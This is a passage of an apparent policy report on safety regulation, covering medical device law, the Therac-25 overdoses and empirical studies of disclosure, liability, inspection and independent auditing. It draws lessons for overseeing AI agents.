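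The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. Three months is too short to know whether the duties have made products safer. The act covers online services only when they form part of a product, so it may not apply to an AI agent that a company offers purely as an online service.

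### Why browser makers succeeded

Browser makers changed practice far more than the card networks did, although both relied on private power. A browser checks a site's certificate every time somebody connects, while a PCI assessor visits at most once a year. Browser makers also had a few hundred certificate authorities to supervise, compared with the card networks' millions of merchants. They had less to lose by being strict, since card networks earn money from the merchants they would exclude. DigiNotar's bankruptcy and the removal of Symantec made the threat of removal credible to other certificate authorities.

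Payment companies and app stores could have similar power over AI agents. They could refuse an agent that doesn't keep a tamper-proof record of its actions, for example, and software could check this automatically. But a domain's owner can usually recognise a false certificate as soon as it appears in a log, whereas a wrong refund in an agent's record is much harder to recognise.

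## How medical devices came to need approval before sale

Software makers have mostly been free to sell products without prior approval, but in the United States, makers of heart valves and pacemakers have needed it since 1976. For the riskiest medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the evidence and decides whether the product may go on sale. The FDA is the strongest gatekeeper in any of the four fields, but most devices never go through that full examination.

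### Devices before 1976

A 1938 law let the FDA act against medical devices, but only after they were on sale. It could seize a device, ask a court to stop its maker, or recommend a prosecution, but it had to prove its case each time. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975) gives the example of the Relaxicisor, a slimming machine that sent electric shocks through the muscles. Hundreds of thousands of people bought one, and the FDA needed five years and about half a million dollars to get it off the market.

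Starting in 1938, new drugs had to be checked before sale, because a medicine made with a toxic solvent had just killed about 100 people. This requirement did not cover medical devices. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) reports that in the 1960s the FDA extended it to certain devices, including a nylon loop for tying off blood vessels, by persuading courts that they were legally drugs.

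In 1969 the government asked Theodore Cooper, who ran the national heart institute, to lead a study of what a device law should contain. His committee searched the scientific literature and found about 10,000 injuries, 731 of them fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths. These figures don't measure how dangerous the devices were, because many of the patients would have died without a device and doctors don't write up every injury. In September 1970 the committee recommended sorting devices by risk and reviewing only some of them before sale.

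### The Dalkon Shield

A few months later A. H. Robins began a big marketing campaign for the Dalkon Shield, a plastic contraceptive that doctors placed in the womb. Robins was a drug company and had never made a medical device. One of the Shield's inventors had published a study that reported a pregnancy rate of 1.1%, without mentioning his financial interest. Later results were closer to 3% to 5%.

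The worst hazard was the tail string, a bundle of hundreds of fine fibres inside a sheath. It could draw bacteria up into the womb, which was especially dangerous for women who became pregnant. In 1971 a quality control supervisor noticed that the string drew up water and suggested sealing its ends with heat. Managers rejected this as too expensive.

More than 2 million women in the United States and 4.5 million worldwide used the Dalkon Shield, according to Mother Jones' *Five Women's Drugs That Shook Up FDA* (2016). The number of reported deaths rose over time. In January 1975, the consumer group Public Citizen (1975) linked the device to at least 14 deaths and 223 pregnancy-related injuries. The Institute of Medicine reports at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages before the new law, and Mother Jones reports at least 18 deaths.

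Doctors could easily miss the pattern. When the CDC, the federal public health agency, surveyed them about the first half of 1973, they reported five deaths among users of all such contraceptives. Only one of the five women had a Dalkon Shield. Five deaths were too few to show that one type was deadlier than another.

Robins stopped selling the device in the United States in June 1974 at the FDA's urging. More than 327,000 people eventually made claims against the company, which filed for bankruptcy in 1985. Most of the liability costs came long after the device had left the American market.

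The Dalkon Shield disaster deserves some of the credit it usually gets for the 1976 law, but it seems to have helped an existing plan through Congress. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2019) says that Congress had been slow because there seemed to be no health crisis, and that the Watergate scandal then delayed it further. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness said that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths. But the Senate had already passed the same bill in February 1974, four months before Robins suspended sales, and the idea of sorting devices by risk came from Cooper's committee. Pacemaker failures and eye infections from lens implants were also causes for concern.

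### Three classes and a shortcut

President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976. They divide devices into three classes:

| Class | Risk | Main safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | General rules on manufacturing, labelling and record-keeping | Tongue depressor |
| II | Moderate | General rules plus specific ones, originally performance standards | Powered wheelchair |
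| III | High, or life-supporting | Premarket approval | Replacement heart valve |

To get premarket approval, the maker has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. For most Class II devices, the maker only has to notify the FDA at least 90 days before sale and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Under the definition of substantial equivalence that Congress adopted in 1990, the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology is different, the maker must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions.

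According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress meant 510(k) as a temporary measure while the FDA classified everything on the market. Instead, 510(k) became the main route for Class II devices. The FDA never wrote performance standards for the vast majority of them, so the only real test left was comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate. By 2011, about 67% of devices entering the market were exempt from premarket review, about a third went through 510(k), and only 1% went through premarket approval. The Supreme Court has quoted estimates that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application and 20 hours on a 510(k) submission.

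### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, needed only a 510(k) notification. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between 1985 and 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account.

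| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
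| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it used a fairly weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to make X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The strong beam could kill a patient if it came on without the target and filter.

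At Tyler, this happened because the operator was good at her job and typed quickly:

1. She entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, filled in the other values and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The software began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
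3. The software checked for changes only while it set the first magnet, so it missed the correction and kept the X-ray beam settings.
4. A separate part of the software did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The screen showed the treatment the operator wanted and "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The high dose of radiation had overloaded the sensors, so the display showed far too small a dose. She pressed a key to continue. Operators often did this, and another clinic reported about 40 minor faults on some days. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first dose and was trying to get off the table when the second hit him.

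The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. While an operator set up a treatment, the software ran the same routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was anything but zero, the software checked the turntable. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 brought it back to zero, and the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" during one of those passes, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the position for lining up the patient. AECL corrected the error by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each pass.

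Neither mistake had to be fatal. AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault, but independent circuits stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, new classes sometimes blew its fuses three times a week, but nobody was hurt. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all these hardware safeguards and relied mostly on software that one person had written over several years. The comparison between the two machines is unusually good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered more than the particular bug.

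AECL handled the accidents badly. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without saying where the number came from. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It then told Yakima that the machine could not have caused the first burn there. After the first Tyler accident, its staff said they knew of no other overdoses. Tyler's own physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault.

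AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA rejected it because it didn't describe the defect or the danger. The agency declared the machine defective in May 1986 but let clinics keep using it under temporary instructions. An AECL manager later said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the last Yakima overdose, but nobody had installed them yet. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell clinics to stop routine treatment. The fifth version of AECL's repair plan, that July, finally included a separate hardware shutdown and an interlock on the turntable.

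### From accident reports to rules for software

The FDA learned about the Tyler overdoses from the Texas health department. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals didn't, and a government study found that the FDA heard about less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals and nursing homes to report. The act also let the FDA order recalls and impose civil penalties, according to the agency's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States*.

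When it passed the act, Congress was concerned about both the Therac-25 and the Björk-Shiley heart valve, which had broken inside hundreds of patients. The act addressed a weakness in regulation that the Therac-25 had made obvious. The FDA's 1978 manufacturing rule covered how companies produced devices but largely not how they designed them, so a company could comply with the rule while making exact copies of dangerous software. When the FDA studied six years of recalls, it traced about 44% of the quality problems to design.

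The 1990 act let the FDA regulate design, which the agency did in a quality regulation published in October 1996. Makers of most Class II and III devices now had to write down what a device needed to do, review the design with someone who wasn't directly responsible for it, and keep records of changes. They also had to check both that the design met its written requirements and that the finished device met its users' needs. The Therac-25 could have passed the first check if nobody had written a requirement about fast typing, but the second would at least have required AECL to watch how experienced operators worked.

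None of this told programmers much about how to write software. The international standard IEC 62304, published in 2006, gave them more detail. It assigns software to a class according to the harm it could contribute to:

| Class | Possible harm | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Plan the work, write requirements, control versions, track problems and, since 2015, test the whole system |
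| B | Injury that isn't serious | Also document the architecture, verify each unit and test the units together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces, and check matters such as the order of events, fault handling and boundary conditions |

The extra checks for class C cover both known Therac-25 faults. The editing fault was a mistake about the order of events, and the counter failed at a boundary, when it passed 255. When a maker chooses a class, it also has to assume that the software will fail, so it can't discount the danger by assigning failure a tiny probability, as AECL did. But it may choose a lower class if something outside the software, such as a hardware interlock, limits the harm.

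IEC 62304 is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it, so following it makes a submission easier. Its main limitation is that it specifies how people should work but sets no acceptable failure rate for the result. A careful team can meet every clause and still misunderstand what a nurse needs. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back after 30 years, also found that software often controlled the hardware backups that designers still used, and a process standard won't help much if a backup fails along with the system it is meant to protect.

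The standard also has rules for software that a maker buys or reuses. For classes B and C, the maker has to state what it needs that software to do and check any published list of its known faults. This works well enough for an operating system, but it would be much harder for an AI agent built on another company's language model, because nobody can write anything close to a full list of the inputs that make a model fail.

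### Does 510(k) let weak evidence through?

The Institute of Medicine thought the 510(k) route had a basic flaw. Equivalence to an older device is reassuring only if someone has shown that the older device is safe, and nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices on sale in 1976. A new device can be cleared as equivalent to one that was itself cleared that way, and so on back to a product that was never properly tested. The FDA generally has to accept any legally marketed device as the basis for comparison, so a device it cleared by mistake can be used to justify clearing others.

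The DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, illustrates the danger of 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, when data from Britain showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

Defenders reply that very few devices cleared this way have led to the most serious kind of recall. Doctors have also used many of the older devices for decades, which is some evidence that they are safe. A full clinical trial for every new powered wheelchair would cost a lot and delay improvements for little benefit. The Institute of Medicine saw no public health crisis and said it wasn't suggesting that any cleared device was unsafe. It complained that the available data were too poor for anyone to be confident either way.

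Of the submissions with new technology that the FDA decided on in the financial years 2005 to 2007, it found 99.5% equivalent to devices already on sale. That figure probably makes the FDA look more lenient than it is, because it leaves out submissions that makers withdrew, and makers who expect to fail have good reason not to apply. The critics still seem right on the main point, that 510(k) is a reasonable way to handle small changes to products that people already understand but a poor way to judge something new. The Therac-25 was roughly the same kind of product as earlier machines, but it no longer had the hardware that had made them safe.

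The institute recommended collecting better data and then replacing 510(k) for Class II devices. The FDA disagreed with abolishing 510(k), which remains the usual route.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

Approval can also protect a maker from lawsuits by people its product harms. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, after his doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, claiming among other things that the design was faulty. But the catheter had premarket approval, and the 1976 law stops states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the law barred their claims, because a jury that finds a design unsafe is in effect setting a different requirement.

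Justice Scalia argued for the majority that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients a device has helped, so it may demand a design that is safer but less effective. Economists have since tested a related fear, that lawsuits discourage new implants. Justice Ginsburg dissented. The Dalkon Shield lawsuits were already under way when Congress passed the law to protect patients, and she doubted that Congress had meant it to take away injured patients' right to sue.

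Despite this protection, patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's own rules. In 1996 the Court had also let a lawsuit over a pacemaker lead proceed because the device had come through 510(k), which tests for equivalence, not safety. It is fairly sensible to protect a maker only if the government has examined the product closely. If makers of AI agents could get the same protection through a quick check of paperwork, victims would lose the right to sue and get very little safety in exchange.

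### Europe's private inspectors

In Europe, the maker of a riskier device chooses and pays a private company, called a notified body, to certify the device. Governments authorise these companies, and no central agency approves most devices. The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some AI systems.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, and at least 300,000 women around the world received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, inspected PIP regularly but announced its visits in advance, so staff could hide the evidence. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had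 to act if it saw signs that something was wrong.

The European Commission had been considering a reform since 2008. It proposed one in 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2017. The regulation requires better clinical evidence, stricter supervision of notified bodies, and a surprise inspection of each certified maker at least every five years. It was due to apply in May 2020, but the pandemic delayed it by a year.

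The next delay came because there weren't enough notified bodies to re-examine everything on the market, and hospitals feared that they would run out of useful devices. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to move to the new rules. If the EU keeps to those dates, the reform will take full effect more than 18 years after the discovery of the PIP fraud.

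### Software that changes after approval

Approving a device before sale works best if the device then stays the same. Makers of AI software want to retrain it as they collect data, but under the usual rules a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission. Makers can now avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, through which the FDA authorises certain future changes as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024).

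A plan has three parts: a list of the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for broken bones in X-ray images might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could allow the maker to release an update only if the program still finds at least 95% of fractures in a separate set of test images and does no worse for older patients. Looking for tumours as well would be a different use, so the maker would need a new submission.

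The FDA accepted such a plan as early as February 2020, for software that guides people taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to accept these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* as final guidance in December 2024. The National Law Review reports a further version in August 2025. The plans are too new to show whether they keep patients as safe as a fresh review would.

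According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the general rules for makers also changed on 2 February 2026, when the quality regulation incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. This made risk management an explicit requirement. American states similarly wrote the engineers' boiler code into law. FDA inspectors can also now read a maker's internal audits, which the 1996 regulation generally let makers keep private.

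A change control plan would suit some AI agents well. The builder of an agent that handles refunds could promise to switch to a new model only after it had passed a fixed set of refund cases. But the plan depends on the builder knowing when the software changes and having tests that would catch a dangerous change. A builder who rents a model from another company may not control when the model is updated or what changes, and could keep such a promise only if the supplier let the builder keep using the old version until the tests were finished.

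## What statistical studies and field experiments show about each driver

Steamboat boilers exploded less often after the 1852 act, but the rate was already falling, so the history alone doesn't show how much of the decline the law caused. To measure a rule's effect, researchers need a field experiment or a natural experiment, with a comparison group that the rule didn't cover.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari illustrates a natural experiment by comparing two states. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft in Colorado, which had adopted a breach notification law, fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people. In New Mexico, which had no such law, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per 100,000 people. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and its estimate is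 only as reliable as the assumption that the two states would have followed the same trend without the law.

### Breach notification laws

Laws requiring organisations to tell people about stolen data took effect at different times in different US states, which makes them convenient to study. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) found no statistically significant effect from 2002 to 2006. Most of the laws were very new, and only 28 states had one by the end of 2006. With data up to 2009, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%.

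In a draft close to the published version, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the fall at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. They had 800 observations, one per state per half-year, and adjusted for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. When they instead measured thefts per 100,000 people, the estimated fall was about 4% and only marginally significant.

The main weakness is that the data come from victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The result is also hard to interpret, because the published abstract describes a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", while the draft's figures cover identity theft from every cause. Breaches account for perhaps 35% of known cases. If the laws affected only those cases, thefts from breaches would have to fall by about 17% to reduce the total by 6.1%. That is a lot to expect from notices that 44% of identity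 theft victims in one survey ignored, although firms may also have improved their security.

Kesari asked which parts of the laws worked. Using a method called synthetic control, Kesari compared each state with a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights so that the average identity theft rate matched the state's own rate before the law. The estimated effect is any gap between the two rates afterwards.

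| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notification | −9.3% |
| Victims' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty to report stolen encrypted data if the thief also got the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the firm considers low-risk | +4.9% |

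Reports to regulators and credit agencies seem to help because those bodies have more skill and resources than the average consumer. The right to sue has less effect, probably because courts tend to dismiss cases in which victims can't show a financial loss. The increase in the last row is surprising. More notices may have led more people to report thefts, but Kesari doubts this because there is little evidence that notices have that effect.

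These estimates are not precise to the decimal places given. The data cover few years before the first laws, and the artificial twins matched the real states least closely for the deadline provision. National firms may also follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would improve outcomes in the comparison states, so the estimates would miss some of the laws' benefit.

Romanosky and colleagues had found that stricter laws worked no better than others. They counted a law as strict if it had a low threshold for reporting, covered every kind of organisation and let victims sue. Two of those three features resemble provisions that did little or no good in Kesari's study, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Who receives a report seems to matter more than how many reports there are.

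### Lawsuits against suppliers and makers

Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer. In 1987 and 1988 DuPont had faced one such lawsuit a year, but by 1994 it faced 135. Large suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials to makers of other implants too.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared US patents on implants with those on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products' own failures might have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. After that, a typical narrow category of implants had 0.56 fewer new patents a year than the 1.54 expected, a fall of 36%. American firms' patents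 also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States.

The suppliers lost little. Implants were a small part of their business, and their patenting of polymers didn't decline. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and within four or five years implant patenting had caught up with patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the law caused the recovery, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

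The study's main weakness is that it counts inventions and not injuries. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits, but the estimate doesn't fully account for injuries those devices might have caused. They do show that liability can do damage when it falls on a supplier that earns little from a risky use and can't judge how safe the final product is. They suggest that AI and robotics could have the same problem. A company that rents a model to a small agent builder is in roughly DuPont's position, although it knows more about the model than DuPont knew about jaw implants.

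Lawsuits against manufacturers can delay new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new product of the same type to the FDA. The drop was about half as large for rivals selling that type of product. Submissions recovered once the litigation ended, and submissions of other product types didn't fall. One reason for the delay is that a victim's lawyer can use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective.

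The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. A smaller share of the problems reported with them involved injury or death. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers didn't know how many patients used each device.

The same study found that reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely only when the public could see them. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept some reports, covering about 100 product categories, in a database that it didn't publish, and the problems recorded there had no effect on lawsuits. This suggests that liability doesn't work without some kind of disclosure.

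Other studies link higher liability to more innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research, though this is only a correlation. Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer equipment. None of these studies measured how many accidents liability prevents, which matters most for safety.

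### Random safety inspections

California's workplace safety agency inspects some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

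The study was less random than its title implies. The researchers didn't have the list the agency had sampled from, so they chose a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review rates the causal evidence as moderate.

The same team later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, most of them factories, warehouses and nursing homes with very high injury rates. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces that the lottery chose and by 4% at those that inspectors visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the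 time, just above the usual limit of 5%. Within the next three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery hadn't chosen, which makes the programme look less effective than it was.

For the same programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection, compared with the summary's 0.8. The difference probably comes from the longer period and from an adjustment for the extra visits. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so it paid roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each serious injury prevented, which is good value even at the higher figure. The researchers estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

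### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check them. In 1996, a court created such a system in the Indian state of Gujarat for factories that could cause heavy pollution. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take all the readings, so auditors must have been skipping some of them.

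Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state regulator. Half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
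- A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably looked believable. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

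Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

This is the best evidence on any of the drivers, because it combines random assignment with a measurement of the harm itself. Its main weakness is that the four changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

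The conflict of interest also arises outside Gujarat. The Gujarat study cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two disagreed more when the first agency had more business at stake. AI companies that have promised to hire external auditors will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat if they also choose and pay those auditors.

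### Trust seals and product approval

A certifier has a similar conflict when it depends on fees from the firms it certifies. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that warned people about spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

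In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman argues that an easily obtained seal attracts dubious sites, which have the most to gain from looking respectable. The seal itself probably didn't make anyone behave worse. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that all the successful ones had to change something before receiving it.

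The study is an observational comparison, and Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe checked how sites handled privacy, which isn't quite what SiteAdvisor measured. But visitors were unlikely to make that distinction, and the finding is a reason to be wary of any seal for AI agents that nearly every applicant can get.

Approval before sale is much harder to obtain. Stern (2017, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*) found that the first firm to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 34% longer for approval than the firms that followed it. The extra wait was 7.2 months, which implies about 21 months for followers and 28 for the first firm. Stern puts the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

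The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in FDA approval. The agency approved devices faster once it had published objective guidelines for their type. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted, and that written guidance can reduce it. The cost figure is a rough calculation, and the study doesn't weigh the delay against any harm that the review prevented.

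Two other studies come closer to doing that. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules for medical devices. They estimate that without the information from required tests, buyers would find new products so risky that the market would shut down. They also estimate that American testing requirements were close to the best level, and that more testing before sale could have increased the total benefit from these devices in Europe by 20%. These estimates depend heavily on a mathematical model of how doctors learn about new products.

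*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types of device. More firms entered the market, innovation increased, and the price of procedures that used the devices fell. According to the Cato Institute's summary, deregulation can even make products safer. Rogers attributes this to firms taking more care because they were more exposed to lawsuits without the FDA's approval. Charles Riegel's claims, by contrast, failed because the FDA had approved his catheter. However, the FDA relaxed the rules only for established types of device, which regulators already knew a good deal about, so the result is weak evidence about removing checks from something new.

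### Licences

Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied licensing with data from a large American website where people hire painters, electricians and other home improvement workers. They compared the same kinds of work in states with stricter and looser licensing rules. Where the rules were stricter, customers received fewer offers and paid higher prices, but they left no better reviews and were no more likely to use the site again. Customers gave far more weight to reviews and prices than to whether a worker had a licence.

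Customer reviews reflect only what customers notice. A homeowner may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire years later. Mark Anderson and colleagues used deaths instead of reviews to study midwives in the early twentieth century, and their results are more favourable to licensing. American states and cities began to require licences at different times, and the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

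The two results are compatible. Basic training could prevent many deaths in childbirth, and by then doctors knew what midwives should do, such as keeping their hands and instruments clean. Agent builders have less settled knowledge to put in an exam, and the ACM objected to licensing software engineers because their field also had too little.

### Disasters and standards

Disasters have the weakest causal evidence of any driver, although their stories are the best known. Researchers can't randomly assign bridge collapses, and the other drivers tend to follow soon after a disaster, which makes their effects hard to separate.

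Chance also distorts before-and-after comparisons. Governments tend to act after an unusually bad run of accidents, such as the seven boiler explosions in eight months that preceded the 1852 act. Such a run is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of the disaster or the law that followed it.

The closest thing to an estimate comes from a study of CT scanners by Galasso and Luo, which they describe in a later paper (2024). They found that heavy news coverage of scanner accidents led the whole industry to innovate more, especially in features that reduce radiation risk. This is decent evidence that a well-publicised accident can redirect research, but the study covers only one product and doesn't show how many patients avoided harm.

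The effect of standards is also hard to isolate. An industry often adopts a standard all at once, which leaves no comparison group, and the firms that adopt one early may already be more careful than the rest. Purchasing rules have the same problem. The federal compiler tests, for example, applied to every vendor that wanted to sell to the government. The evidence for both drivers is therefore still mostly historical, but that doesn't mean they are weaker than liability or inspection.

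### Whether the results apply to agents

Most of these studies relied on existing counts of things such as injuries, patents or pollution. Nobody has a comparable count of the harm that AI agents do. A new duty to report incidents would also raise the number of known incidents at first, so an effective law could appear to be failing.

Comparison groups would also be harder to find, because many agents depend on the same few models. If one state's law leads a supplier to change its model, agents that use it in every other state change too.

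The delay before publication is another difficulty. The federal inspection study covered 2001 to 2010 and came out in 2023. Factories change slowly enough that its results are still useful, but a similar study of agents would describe systems that people had stopped using years earlier.

The finding on auditors probably carries over best to AI agents, because it depends on who pays the auditor rather than on the technology. Repeating an auditor's tests could be much cheaper for software than for a factory, so a regulator could check far more than 20% of the tests. The regulator would need access to the same version of the agent, and the tests would have to measure something that matters.

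The conditions in this table are mostly inferences from the settings in which researchers found an effect or failed to find one.

| Driver | Measured effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | About 6% fewer identity thefts, and perhaps 10% fewer when a regulator also gets the report | Whoever receives the report can act on it |
| Liability | 36% fewer implant patents after lawsuits against suppliers; about 40% lower chance of a new product during lawsuits against makers, with signs of safer devices | The lawsuit reaches whoever controls the risk, and victims can find out about it |
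| Inspection | 3% to 9% fewer serious injuries in the federal lottery | Inspectors know what to look for |
| External audit | 80% fewer false passes, and less pollution | The audited firm doesn't choose or pay the auditor, somebody repeats the readings, and a regulator acts on them |
| Certification | Sites with an easy seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy (a correlation) | The certificate is hard to get without good work |
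| Approval before sale | A wait 7.2 months longer for the first product of its type | Published guidelines tell firms what evidence they need |
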